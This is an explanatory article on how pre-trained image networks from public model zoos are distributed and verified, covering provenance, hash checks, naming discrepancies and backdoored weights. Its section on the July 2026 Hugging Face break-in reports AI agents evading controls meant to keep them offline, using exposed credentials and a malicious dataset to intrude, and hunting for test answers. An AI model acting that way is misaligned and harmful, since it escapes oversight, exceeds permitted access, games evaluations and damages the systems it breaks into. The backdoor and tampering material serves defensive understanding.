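# Pre-trained image networks from public model zoos: how they are distributed, verified and trusted

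## What a model zoo is and what a downloaded file contains

A model zoo is a public collection of pre-trained neural networks, usually kept alongside a software framework that can run them. Each entry offers a file of numbers that gives the user a working image classifier without having to train one. An early zoo developed around Caffe, a framework from BAIR, an AI research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The newer frameworks PyTorch and Keras download these files automatically the first time a program needs them. On large platforms known as model hubs, such as Hugging Face, anyone can upload a model. The person or organisation that releases a file is its publisher, who may not have trained the model.

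AlexNet, VGG and Inception are among the best-known networks in model zoos. Few users have trained these networks themselves, and most accept the downloaded file without checking it.

### Convolutional networks, architecture and weights

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network turns that grid into a list of scores, one for every label it can give. Most of its layers use filters, which are small grids of numbers, often three by three. The first layer slides each filter across the image, and at each position the computer multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge, so one pass produces a map of where that pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so later layers can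 respond to textures and parts of objects. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, commonly by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The last few layers are often fully connected, meaning every output depends on every input, and the final one produces the scores.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the computation in a single layer as

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

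where a_{i−1} is the output of the layer before, w_i and b_i are the layer's weights and biases, and φ is a fixed function such as replacing every negative number with zero. In everyday use "weights" covers the biases too, and "parameters" means much the same thing.

A person usually chooses the architecture, which is the number, kind, size and order of the layers. Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. It runs labelled images through the network, measures how wrong the scores are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times.

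A network's architecture and weights are distributed separately. PyTorch's source code defines AlexNet, an image network, in a short stretch of Python and gives a download address for the weights file. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists several ways to load ResNet-50, another image network. With one set of weights, the network classifies 76.1% of standard test images correctly, and with a newer set, 80.9%. A third option fills the same layers with random numbers, which should do no better than guessing. Nearly everything that makes the network useful or harmful is therefore in the weights, and nobody can judge those by reading the numbers.

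### ImageNet and the three networks

All three networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Its makers gathered the pictures from the web and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to label them. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the contest drew more than fifty institutions. Its classification task has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images for checking the result. In a zoo's description of an image classifier, "trained on ImageNet" normally refers to this smaller set. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring label is right. Top-5 error is the share for which the right label is not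 among the five highest-scoring ones.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

VGG is named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group and came second in the 2014 classification contest. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested how much depth alone could improve accuracy. They used very small filters in almost every layer and stacked more layers. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same patch as a single 7×7 layer, but use only 27 weights for every 49 in the larger one. They released two of their networks, including VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights.

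A 22-layer version of Inception called GoogLeNet won the same contest. Its building block runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. It first uses 1×1 filters, which need little computation, to reduce the number of maps that the larger filters must process. GoogLeNet has a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced Inception in *Going deeper with convolutions* and took the name from an earlier paper, "Network in network", and the internet meme "we need to go deeper". Most zoos now carry Inception-v3, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*.

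The figures for the downloads below come from PyTorch's *alexnet*, PyTorch's *vgg16* and PyTorch's *torchvision.models.inception v3*.

| Network | Year of paper | Parameters in the paper | Parameters in the download | File size | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 61,100,840 | 233.1 MB | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 138 million | 138,357,544 | 527.8 MB | 71.6% |
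| Inception-v3 | 2015 | under 25 million | 27,161,264 | 103.9 MB | 77.3% |

These are old networks, and the best entry in PyTorch's current list reaches 88.6%. They remain on offer all the same.

A weights file is little more than a set of number grids, each labelled with the name of its layer. Each number takes four bytes, so the file's size in bytes is almost exactly four times the parameter count. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters, each 3×3 across three colour channels, for a total of 1,728 weights and 64 biases. Its first fully connected layer connects 25,088 inputs to 4,096 outputs, which takes about 102.8 million weights, or about three quarters of the network's total.

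The weights leave out much of what a user needs. The network produces 1,000 scores in a fixed order, and PyTorch keeps the matching list of labels (tench, goldfish, great white shark and 997 more) in its code. The code also holds the instructions for resizing and rescaling a photograph before it goes into the network, and PyTorch warns that a mistake there can lower accuracy or give wrong outputs. The weights also come without a list of the images used to train them.

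### Why people download, and what they do with the file

Training was slow when these networks were new. AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), and a single VGG network took two to three weeks on four. Faster hardware has since shortened training. A lack of data is harder to overcome, because few people have a million labelled photographs of the things they want to recognise. A large network trained from scratch on only a few thousand photographs will tend to memorise them and do badly on new ones.

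Transfer learning avoids this by adapting a network that someone else has already trained. Suppose a user wants to sort photographs into 102 categories and has 30 examples of each, or 3,060 in all. The steps below adapt a Keras recipe for Inception-v3 to VGG-16.

1. Load VGG-16 with its ImageNet weights but without its three fully connected layers. The 13 convolutional layers that remain hold 14.7 million weights, and they turn each photograph into 512 small maps.
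2. Average each map down to one number and add a new layer that turns those 512 numbers into 102 scores. This layer has 52,326 weights, all random at first.
3. Freeze the convolutional layers, so that their weights cannot change, and train only the new layer on the 3,060 photographs.
4. If the result is not good enough, unfreeze the last few convolutional layers and train again in very small steps.

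The numbers in this example match Caltech-101, an image collection on which Simonyan and Zisserman tried a close variant of this method. They removed only VGG-16's final layer, froze the rest, and trained a simple classifier on the 4,096 numbers the network then produced for each photograph. The classifier got 91.8% of the photographs held back for testing right, averaged over the categories. Gu and colleagues write that adapting a network this way takes a few hours on one GPU and often gives results as good as any available.

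Reusing pre-trained weights works because the early layers learn features useful for almost any picture. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) note in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that many networks trained on photographs learn much the same first layer, full of edge-like stripes and blobs of colour, whatever the task. Later layers are more specialised. The benefit shrinks as the new task differs more from the original, but even weights from a distant task can work better than random ones.

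PyTorch offers a second VGG-16 file for this purpose. Only its convolutional layers hold valid values, so it cannot classify images, although it has the same listed size and parameter count as the ordinary file.

If the user in the example stops after the third step, more than 99% of the weights in the retrained model are exactly as the publisher supplied them. Any flaws in those weights also remain, and Gu and colleagues showed that deliberately planted misbehaviour can survive retraining.

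### Five questions to ask of a download

A user who wants to rely on such a file has five separate things to find out.

1. Is it the model its name suggests? "VGG-16" is strictly the name of an architecture, and anyone can train that architecture on any data. PyTorch's own VGG-16 classifier is a fresh training run with a simplified recipe, not a copy of Oxford's weights.

2. Is it the file that the publisher released? A download can break off halfway, and an intruder can replace a file on a server. The usual check is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file changes.

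3. Who published it? Hugging Face's *Model card for vgg16_bn.tv_in1k* describes a VGG-16 variant whose architecture comes from Oxford and whose weights come from PyTorch's zoo, so the party offering the download is neither the designer nor the trainer. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check against the file. Provenance is a wider matter than the publisher's name: it is the record of what data, code and people produced a model.

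4. Does opening it run code? Some formats hold only numbers. Others, including Python's widely used pickle format, can carry instructions that the computer carries out as it loads the file.

5. Does it behave as expected on every input, including inputs nobody tested? A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and that appears only on chosen inputs. Testing cannot rule one out by brute force. A VGG-16 input consists of 150,528 colour values, so the number of possible images runs to more than 360,000 digits, and the standard ImageNet check uses 50,000 of them.

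Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose a fictional group called OpenVisionLab posts a file named vgg16-imagenet.pth on a model hub, and a user finds that the file's hash matches the one on the download page. The match shows that the file is the one the lab posted, but the hash would still match if the lab had posted the wrong model by mistake.

Suppose the lab did attach the right model, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Someone could still have added code that copies the user's passwords when the file opens, and the model would classify photographs as well as before. A format that holds only numbers removes that danger, but a stranger could still post such a file under OpenVisionLab's name.

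Checking for the lab's signature would reveal that a file came from a stranger, but it would not show what happened during training. Someone, perhaps a contractor the lab had hired, could have trained the signed model to label any photograph containing a small yellow square as a goldfish. A harmless file can also fail a check. If a colleague saves an unaltered copy of the model in another format, the hash will no longer match, even if every prediction stays the same.

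## How pre-trained networks reach their users

In 2017 the Caffe Model Zoo was the most popular source of pre-trained networks. Its copy of AlexNet shows how a weights file got from the person who trained it to a user's computer, and how many people could have changed it on the way. Automatic downloads and model hubs have since reduced the number of steps for users and changed who can alter the file.

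### The route of Caffe's AlexNet

BAIR supplied four trained models with Caffe and named the person who had trained each one. The models were two versions of AlexNet, a GoogLeNet, and R-CNN, which finds objects within a picture. Evan Shelhamer, Caffe's lead developer, trained the version of AlexNet that follows the AlexNet paper more closely.

A Caffe model was a folder with a description of the layers, a readme file and a weights file. Weights were often too large for GitHub, the site where Caffe's developers kept their code, so AlexNet's weights were on a separate server, and the readme listed their address.

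The AlexNet readme survives in an August 2018 copy of Caffe in the archive of Debian, a free operating system. BAIR listed six items at the top: the model's name, the weights file's name and download address, the licence, a 40-character SHA-1 hash and a version number for Caffe's code. Below them is a short account of the training, which differed from the original in two ways. BAIR left out a step that varied the lighting of the photographs, and started some biases at 0.1 because the network learned nothing when they started at 1. The published weights come from iteration 360,000 and classify 57.1% of the validation images correctly. The readme is a useful record of the model's origin, but readers have to trust BAIR for all of it.

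BAIR's licence for the weights is a single word, "unrestricted". BAIR explained on its zoo page that some of the training photographs might be under copyright. Its researchers believed they could still share the weights freely because the release contained none of the photographs, but the university did not guarantee that they could.

The file reached a user in five steps, and different people could interfere at each.

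1. Shelhamer trained the network. Whoever trains a model, or has access to the training computer or the photographs, can alter the result before anyone computes a hash.
2. BAIR put the readme into Caffe's source code. Anyone with permission to edit that code could change the address and the hash together, and so could a thief with one of their passwords. Debian's packagers could do the same in Debian's copy.
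3. BAIR put the weights on its own server. The server's administrators, or an intruder, could replace the file there.
4. The file crossed the internet over plain HTTP, the unencrypted form of the web's transfer protocol. Whoever ran a link along the way, such as a café's Wi-Fi network or an internet provider, could substitute another file.
5. A script on the user's computer saved the file and compared its hash with the one in the readme. By this stage only someone with access to that computer could change anything.

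Authors outside BAIR listed their models on a wiki page that anyone could edit. An entry usually linked to the model's readme, which was kept in a gist, a small GitHub page with a revision history and room for comments. Authors chose where to host the weights, and BAIR mentioned that the file-sharing service Dropbox worked fine.

The wiki was the easiest place for an attacker to start. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker could add a backdoored model as a new entry, or edit an existing entry to link to a gist the attacker controlled. That gist could include the backdoored file's correct hash, so the script would accept the file.

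Caffe's *download_model_binary.py* script takes both the download address and the hash from the model's readme. It can detect a file substituted on the server or the network, because that file won't match the hash. It cannot detect a false readme that gives the address of a different file along with that file's hash.

When the download script finds a mismatch, it prints a message that the model did not download correctly, with an instruction to run the script again, and then stops. It leaves the rejected weights in the model's folder under the expected name, so a user who overlooks the message can still load them. The message suggests a faulty connection, so a user who reads it has no reason to suspect that someone replaced the file.

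### The 2017 audit of the zoo

Gu and colleagues examined the zoo after showing that a backdoor could survive transfer learning. The result would have mattered little if few people reused trained networks, so they first checked how common reuse was. One paper on reusing the features of pre-trained networks already had more than 1,300 citations, and several tutorials recommended the method. They then looked at how users found and downloaded the models.

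The zoo had 39 models at the time, mostly for image recognition, including networks for identifying flowers, faces and car models. Of the gists the zoo linked to, 22 gave no SHA-1 hash. If each model had one gist, that is more than half the zoo. The 2018 copy of the script rejects any readme without a hash, so people who wanted these models probably downloaded the weights by hand, with no published hash to check them against.

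The gist for Network in Network, the design from which Inception took its name, gave a hash, but it did not match the file at the download address. The page had 49 stars, which GitHub users give to pages they like or want to find again, and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

Gu and colleagues suspect that the hash did not match because the author uploaded newer weights and forgot to update it. The gist's revision history showed one earlier change to the hash, but neither the old hash nor the new one matched the current file.

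That is plausible, but the evidence also fits an attack. An attacker who could edit the gist would probably have posted a matching hash, but one who had broken into the file server and could not edit the gist would have left this mismatch. The author could have settled the matter by confirming that the current file was the right one.

Gu and colleagues conclude that tampering is unlikely to be noticed even when it makes the hash invalid. Their case supports the narrower claim that a wrong hash could stay on a well-used page without a public complaint. Some of the 24 comments may be older than the mismatch, and other commenters may have downloaded the file by hand and never computed its hash. Anyone who used the script should have seen an error on every attempt, but the weights were already on their disk by then and may well have worked.

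The hash mismatch is also a single case. The paper does not give the number of files whose hashes were checked, so readers cannot work out how common mismatches were. It also does not report finding a tampered model in the zoo. The missing hashes are stronger evidence of a general weakness, because they affected 22 pages and left even careful users with no published hash to compare with their files.

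The paper recommends that users download models from trusted sources over connections that protect the file in transit, and that repositories require digital signatures. An encrypted connection would have prevented an attack at the fourth step of the AlexNet route, but not one made by editing the wiki.

### How conversion spreads a file

Caffe files could not be used directly in other frameworks, so programmers wrote scripts to convert them. Gu and colleagues list scripts for TensorFlow, Keras, Theano, MXNet, Apple's CoreML and Intel's neon. An altered model in the Caffe zoo could therefore reach people who had never used Caffe.

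A converter reads each grid of numbers from the old file, puts the numbers in the order the new framework uses, and writes them to a new file under that framework's layer names. For example, each filter in VGG-16's first layer has 27 weights, nine for each of the three colours. One framework may store all nine weights for the first colour, then the nine for the second, then the nine for the third. Another may store the three weights for the top left corner, one per colour, then the three for the next position. Both files contain the same numbers, but the converted file has a different hash because its bytes are in a different order.

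The documentation for an early version of Keras describes four networks trained on ImageNet. The Keras developers trained only Inception-v3 themselves. They ported VGG-16 and VGG-19 from weights released by Oxford, and ResNet-50 from weights released by Kaiming He, one of that network's designers.

A hash of the Keras VGG-16 file can show that the file has not changed since it was converted from Oxford's weights, but it cannot detect earlier changes. If someone had altered Oxford's weights before the conversion, the Keras file would contain those changes, including any backdoor, and still match its own hash. PyTorch's VGG-16 classifier would not be affected, because it comes from a separate training run. If Oxford replaced a faulty file, Keras users would keep the fault until someone repeated the conversion.

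A programmer with both the original and converted files can check the conversion by putting the numbers back into the same order and comparing them one by one. If the converter only rearranged them, they should agree exactly. Some converters also round the numbers to make the file smaller, which makes small differences normal and the comparison harder to judge.

Conversion is still common on model hubs, and a converted copy can be downloaded more often than the original. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed about 14,000 downloads for flint, a text model from the account RecursiveSI, and 178,000 for a copy from another account, unsloth, in GGUF, a format widely used for running models on ordinary computers. More than nine in ten of those downloads therefore came from an account other than the original publisher's. The same can happen with image networks.

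### From zoos to automatic downloads and hubs

Keras automatically downloads the weights when a user runs the instruction VGG16(weights='imagenet'), and stores them in a folder on the user's computer. Torchvision, PyTorch's library for image models, works in much the same way. PyTorch Hub extends this to models from other publishers. The user names a GitHub repository (a project's folder of files), and PyTorch downloads its code and runs it to build the network, usually with trained weights.

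These systems removed the most exposed step in the Caffe route, since a stranger cannot redirect a Keras or torchvision download by editing a wiki. The library's developers can still change the download address, and whoever runs the server can still replace the file. With PyTorch Hub, the owner of the named repository can do both.

Automatic downloading also hid the background information. A Caffe user who ran the script had a folder containing a readme, and BAIR's readme for AlexNet named the trainer and the licence. A Keras user can load VGG-16, retrain its last layer and use the result without learning that the weights came from Oxford.

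Berkeley's page for the Caffe zoo was still online in March 2026, but that is weak evidence that anyone still maintains the models, especially the community ones, whose weights are hosted on their authors' own servers and Dropbox accounts. The Caffe software itself has aged. Debian's archive lists it only under bullseye, a 2021 release, and the code there is the 2018 copy.

Model hubs are far larger. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its users and public models both nearly doubled in 2025, to 13 million users and more than 2 million models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gives later figures of more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, and adds that over 200,000 companies use the platform. In late October 2026 the hub listed 3,192,960 models, about 82,000 times as many as the Caffe zoo had in 2017. None of the top 30 models on that list was labelled an image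 classifier, but the old networks are on the hub too.

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the hub keeps its models in repositories based on Git, a system for recording successive versions of files. Only the account that owns a repository and the people it authorizes can change the files there directly. Users can look up when a file changed, and a program can request a particular version instead of the latest. A stranger can still open an account with a misleading name.

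A hub also puts many models under one company's control. An intruder on BAIR's server could have replaced only the models stored there. Hugging Face manages the weights, descriptions and change histories of millions of models.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. He promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. The sale had not closed by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the target.

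### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's August technical report, summarised by Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials together with weaknesses in the company's systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, writes that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

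The agents got in through a malicious dataset rather than a model. Hugging Face's servers process datasets that people upload, and this one made a server run the agents' instructions. The agents then collected more credentials and moved into other internal systems. According to OpenAI's account, as related by Avcioglu, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions. Forlini reports that most of these failed.

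Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. An internal research model had driven most of the attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that it never intended to release that model and has since deactivated it.

People who download models mainly need to know whether the agents altered any files on the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the platform). The company also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. Avcioglu's summary of OpenAI's report, from six weeks later, does not mention an altered model either.

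According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code and no sign that the agents had written to a database from the machines it examined. Dubach adds that this does not prove the agents lacked the access to make changes. The reconstruction of the attack covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the company was investigating its own systems. Its first statement came three days after the attack ended, while it was still working out whether the agents had reached any customer data.

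Still, the models are more likely unchanged than not. The agents were looking for test answers, and replacing an image classifier would not have helped them. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's report told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems ran in a trial mode, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

Users who kept a copy of a model from before 9 July, or a note of its hash, can compare it with the file now on the hub. If the two match, the break-in did not change that file. If they differ, the first place to look for an explanation is the repository's history, since the publisher may just have uploaded a new version.

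## Models that share a name but differ

A name such as "AlexNet" can refer to the layer arrangement in the 2012 paper, the way its authors trained the network, or the exact weights they ended up with. More than one file can fit each meaning, so the name alone cannot confirm that a user has a particular file, as a hash can.

Even the original AlexNet went through several versions. Alex Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining it, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). When the Computer History Museum published the 2012 code in March 2025, a team at Google helped the museum identify which version to release. Hsu adds that many GitHub repositories named "AlexNet" contain recreations based on the paper.

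### One name, several layouts

The network in the 2012 paper has 96 filters in its first layer, while torchvision's AlexNet has 64. In *alexnet.py*, the file that defines the network, PyTorch's developers explain that they followed a later paper, *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014). That paper joins the two parallel halves of the original network into one. The table gives the number of filters in each convolutional layer, with totals derived from the layer sizes.

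| Layer | 2012 paper | Footnote in the 2014 paper | torchvision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 256 | 192 | 192 |
| 3 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| 4 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| 5 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Parameters in the whole network | 60.97 million | 61.84 million | 61.10 million |

Torchvision's network has 256 filters in its fourth layer, while both papers give 384. The 384 in the footnote is probably a misprint, because Krizhevsky also writes that the joined network has 0.2% more parameters than the original. Torchvision's layout fits that figure, but the footnote's layout would have 1.4% more.

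Torchvision's AlexNet also leaves out response normalisation, a step in the 2012 network that reduces a filter's output where neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same spot. Nervana, the company behind the neon framework, left the step out of its AlexNet too, which its *neon alexnet implementation* (2016) describes as "inspired by" the paper. The step has no weights, so neither the parameter count nor the weights file shows whether a network uses it. A user could load weights trained with the step into a network without it and get worse predictions with no error message.

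The Inception family has similar differences. Torchvision's GoogLeNet uses 3×3 filters in places where the design has 5×5, and a comment in PyTorch's code calls this "a known bug". Correcting the code alone would make the existing weights unusable, because a 3×3 filter has nine numbers in each grid and a 5×5 filter needs 25. In the PyTorch forum thread *Pretrained inception_v3 not matched with research paper*, a user listed several Inception-v3 layers that did not match the paper, and the reply was that torchvision had followed Google's TensorFlow version instead.

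### One layout, many sets of weights

Even if everyone agreed on the layout, the training would still vary. BAIR calls its Caffe model a "replication" of AlexNet, but lists two differences, both in training. Its readme also shows that a single training run can produce several candidates for the name. The network reached its best validation accuracy, 57.258%, at iteration 358,000, but BAIR published the weights from iteration 360,000, which score slightly lower. Torchvision's weights come from what its developers call a simplified training recipe.

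Krizhevsky's 2014 experiments show how small changes in training can affect a model's accuracy. He trained the same network design on the same photographs, going through them 90 times in each run, but varied the batch size, which is the number of images the network processes before each adjustment of its weights. He scaled the size of the adjustments to match. The network mislabelled 42.33% of the 50,000 validation images when trained with batches of 128 on one GPU, and 43.28% when trained with batches of 1,024 on eight GPUs, a difference of 475 images.

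Repeating a training recipe without any deliberate change also gives a different model. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times. The runs differed only in the randomly chosen starting weights, image order and changes made to each image. Average accuracy was 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, but two of the models gave different labels to an average of 15.2% of the 50,000 test images.

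This rate of disagreement is known as churn. For two sets of weights w₁ and w₂, it is

Churn(w₁, w₂) = P(ŷ(x; w₁) ≠ ŷ(x; w₂))

where x is a randomly chosen image and ŷ(x; w) is the label that the network with weights w gives it. Two models that are both right about an image must agree, so they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Churn therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For two models with 76% accuracy the limit is 48%, and churn could be anything from zero up to that. Their accuracy figures alone cannot narrow the range.

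Bhojanapalli and colleagues then tried to remove the randomness by fixing the starting weights and the order of the images. They used a smaller network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. On an ordinary processor, repeated runs gave models that agreed on every test image. On GPUs, which most people use for training, the weights began to differ within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on 3.7% of the images. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training magnifies these tiny differences. Even a publisher who kept the full recipe for an ImageNet network would therefore be unlikely to recreate the published weights exactly.

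This matters to anyone who replaces one AlexNet with another of equal accuracy. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that changes in individual predictions can disrupt systems built around the earlier model, even when accuracy does not improve. For example, a photo archive that files pictures by predicted label would put many of them in different folders after the replacement.

Only the third meaning, a particular set of weights, identifies a single model, and even then the files can differ. For example, a Hugging Face page offers PyTorch's AlexNet weights converted for another framework, Lucid, with the same reported accuracy of 56.522%.

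### Four zoos compared

Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues (2022), in *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks*, studied how much models of the same name differ in practice. They started with 11 popular zoos, each maintained alongside a machine-learning framework, and chose the four with the most architectures in common: TensorFlow Model Garden, the ONNX Model Zoo, torchvision and Keras. They compared 36 image-classification architectures, each of which appeared in at least two of the four.

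The researchers used the accuracy figures that the zoos reported and did not run the models on ImageNet themselves. Among the ten architectures with the largest accuracy gaps, the best and worst versions differed by 1.23 to 2.62 percentage points. The largest gap amounts to 1,310 of the 50,000 validation images.

A gap of that size can outweigh the choice of architecture. Keras reported 76.6% accuracy for its ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, and torchvision reported 78.31% for its own. Torchvision's smaller ResNet-101 scored 77.37%, so it was more accurate than the deeper Keras network. No zoo was reliably the best. Torchvision had the highest accuracy for 48% of the architectures it offered and the lowest for 41%.

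Chance probably does not explain the largest gaps. Montes and colleagues cite earlier work in which training randomness alone changed accuracy by up to 10.8%, but ImageNet scores were far more stable in the ResNet experiment above. A gap of 1.23 points is about 11 times the standard deviation in that experiment. Differences in layout or training recipe are more likely causes, and so are differences in testing, because the zoos did not all prepare their images in the same way. The study relied on reported figures, which are not enough to separate these causes or rule out a mistake in a zoo's own test.

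The study's comparison of how much computation the networks need is better supported, because Montes and colleagues measured this themselves. They counted the arithmetic operations each network performs on one image. They call this count latency, although the time a user waits also depends on the hardware. Among the ten largest gaps, the heavier version needed 9% to 131% more operations than the lighter one.

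The 131% gap came from SqueezeNet 1.0, a small network for devices with little computing power. Torchvision's version needed 819 million operations, 2.31 times as many as ONNX's. ONNX also offered SqueezeNet 1.1, a later design that it advertised as needing 2.4 times less computation than 1.0. But its two models had the same operation count, so switching between them would have saved no computing time. Montes and colleagues concluded that ONNX was offering version 1.1 under the name 1.0.

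Some of these differences had a documented cause. TensorFlow Model Garden's versions of ResNet V2, a revised ResNet design, needed over 85% more operations than the lightest versions in other zoos. They take 299×299-pixel images, which have 78% more pixels than the 224×224 images used in the original paper. The zoo listed the image size but did not make clear how much computation it added.

A model that departs from the original paper can also improve on it. Keras changed some connections in its ResNet V2 50 and used filters that move across the image in larger steps. Its version needed 3.49 billion operations, compared with 4.12 billion for ONNX's, and had a slightly higher reported accuracy (76% versus 75.81%). Montes and colleagues suggest that zoos use a well-known name to mean "based on" a design, while users may take it to mean an exact copy.

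The study describes the zoos as they were in 2022, and the figures have since changed. PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 weights classify 2,364 more validation images correctly than its older ones, although the two files share a name, layout and publisher. That difference is larger than any accuracy gap the study found between zoos.

### What people expect a name to mean

Better naming would help, but users disagree about what should count as a new model. In *I see models being a whole other thing*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023) surveyed 108 Hugging Face users about which changes call for a new model type or architecture name rather than a suffix on the old one. A changed training method had the most support, at 40%, while 31% chose adding or removing layers in the main part of the network and 29% chose changing the training data. No change had majority support, so a publisher who keeps the name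 "AlexNet" after altering a layer is following a common view.

The researchers also analysed 14,296 names of models with more than 50 downloads. About 85% of the names included the architecture. Only 11% gave a version, although 48% of the survey's respondents wanted one. Without a version, users cannot tell from the name whether they have torchvision's old ResNet-50 weights or its new ones.

Of the 52 people who explained how they would notice a wrong name, 36 said they read the model's description or other information supplied with it. That information usually comes from the same publisher as the name, so it may repeat the same mistake. Twenty-four said they inspect the model itself, for instance by displaying its layers or running it on examples. Some people gave both answers.

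Jiang and colleagues built a tool called DARA to automate part of this inspection. It loads a model, records how the layers connect and how large they are, and predicts the type of model from that record. A prediction that differs from the publisher's label may indicate an error. In their tests, DARA identified the type correctly at least 94% of the time, but the more specific architecture label only 72% of the time. A tool like this could catch a ResNet labelled as a VGG network, but it could not distinguish two AlexNets with the same layers and different weights, because it does not use the values of the weights.

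### Using accuracy to identify a model

A user who cannot tell two files apart by name or layout can run the model and check whether it reaches the accuracy its publisher reported. For torchvision's AlexNet, this means preparing all 50,000 validation images as PyTorch prescribes, running them through the network and counting how many it labels correctly. The reported accuracy of 56.522% corresponds to 28,261 correctly labelled images. An unaltered copy should come within a few images of that number, because only small rounding differences should affect the result.

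Test scores are comparable with the publisher's only if the images are prepared the same way. BAIR tested its AlexNet on the central part of each photograph, and notes that averaging the predictions for ten different crops should give a slightly higher score with the same model file.

The number of images also matters. With only 1,000 randomly chosen validation images, the measured accuracy of a model like AlexNet would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, which could easily hide a real one-point gap. On the full set of 50,000, a one-point gap is 500 images, far too many to come from rounding.

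A gap like that is worth investigating, though the most likely explanation is harmless. The user may have resized the images incorrectly or downloaded a newer set of weights. A score near 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories, suggests that the labels are in the wrong order or the weights never loaded.

An accuracy score that matches the reported figure rules out a badly damaged file and most mistakes in preparing the images, but it does not show that the user has the publisher's model. The ten ResNet models had almost the same accuracy and still disagreed on thousands of images. A model with a backdoor can reach the same score. If the reported figure comes from the same page as the file, someone who replaced the model could also have changed the figure to match.

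A user who has a trusted copy of the model, or a list of its predictions, can run a much more sensitive test by comparing individual predictions. Two separately trained models with a churn of 15.2% would agree on all of 100 randomly chosen images only about once in 15 million tries, so 100 photographs can reveal a substitute that the full accuracy test would miss. The method works less well if someone has slightly altered the published weights, because the altered model may agree with the original on nearly every ordinary photograph.

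## What a matching hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns the word "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Programmers write these values in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits (0 to 9 and a to f), each standing for four bits. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so it takes 32 digits to write. SHA-1 hashes have 40 digits and SHA-256 hashes have 64.

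All three functions read a file in blocks of 64 bytes. The computer starts from a fixed value, mixes the first block into it, then mixes each later block into the result. The final value is the hash. The VGG-16 file has about 8.6 million blocks, and changing one bit in any of them gives a hash that looks unrelated to the old one.

A hash check compares the hash of the downloaded file with the published one. A match means that the download is identical to the file used to compute the published hash, unless someone has deliberately made a different file with the same hash. A mismatch proves that the two files differ.

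### Collisions and second preimages

There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so different files with the same hash must exist. How hard they are to find depends on whether an attacker can choose both files or has to match an existing one.

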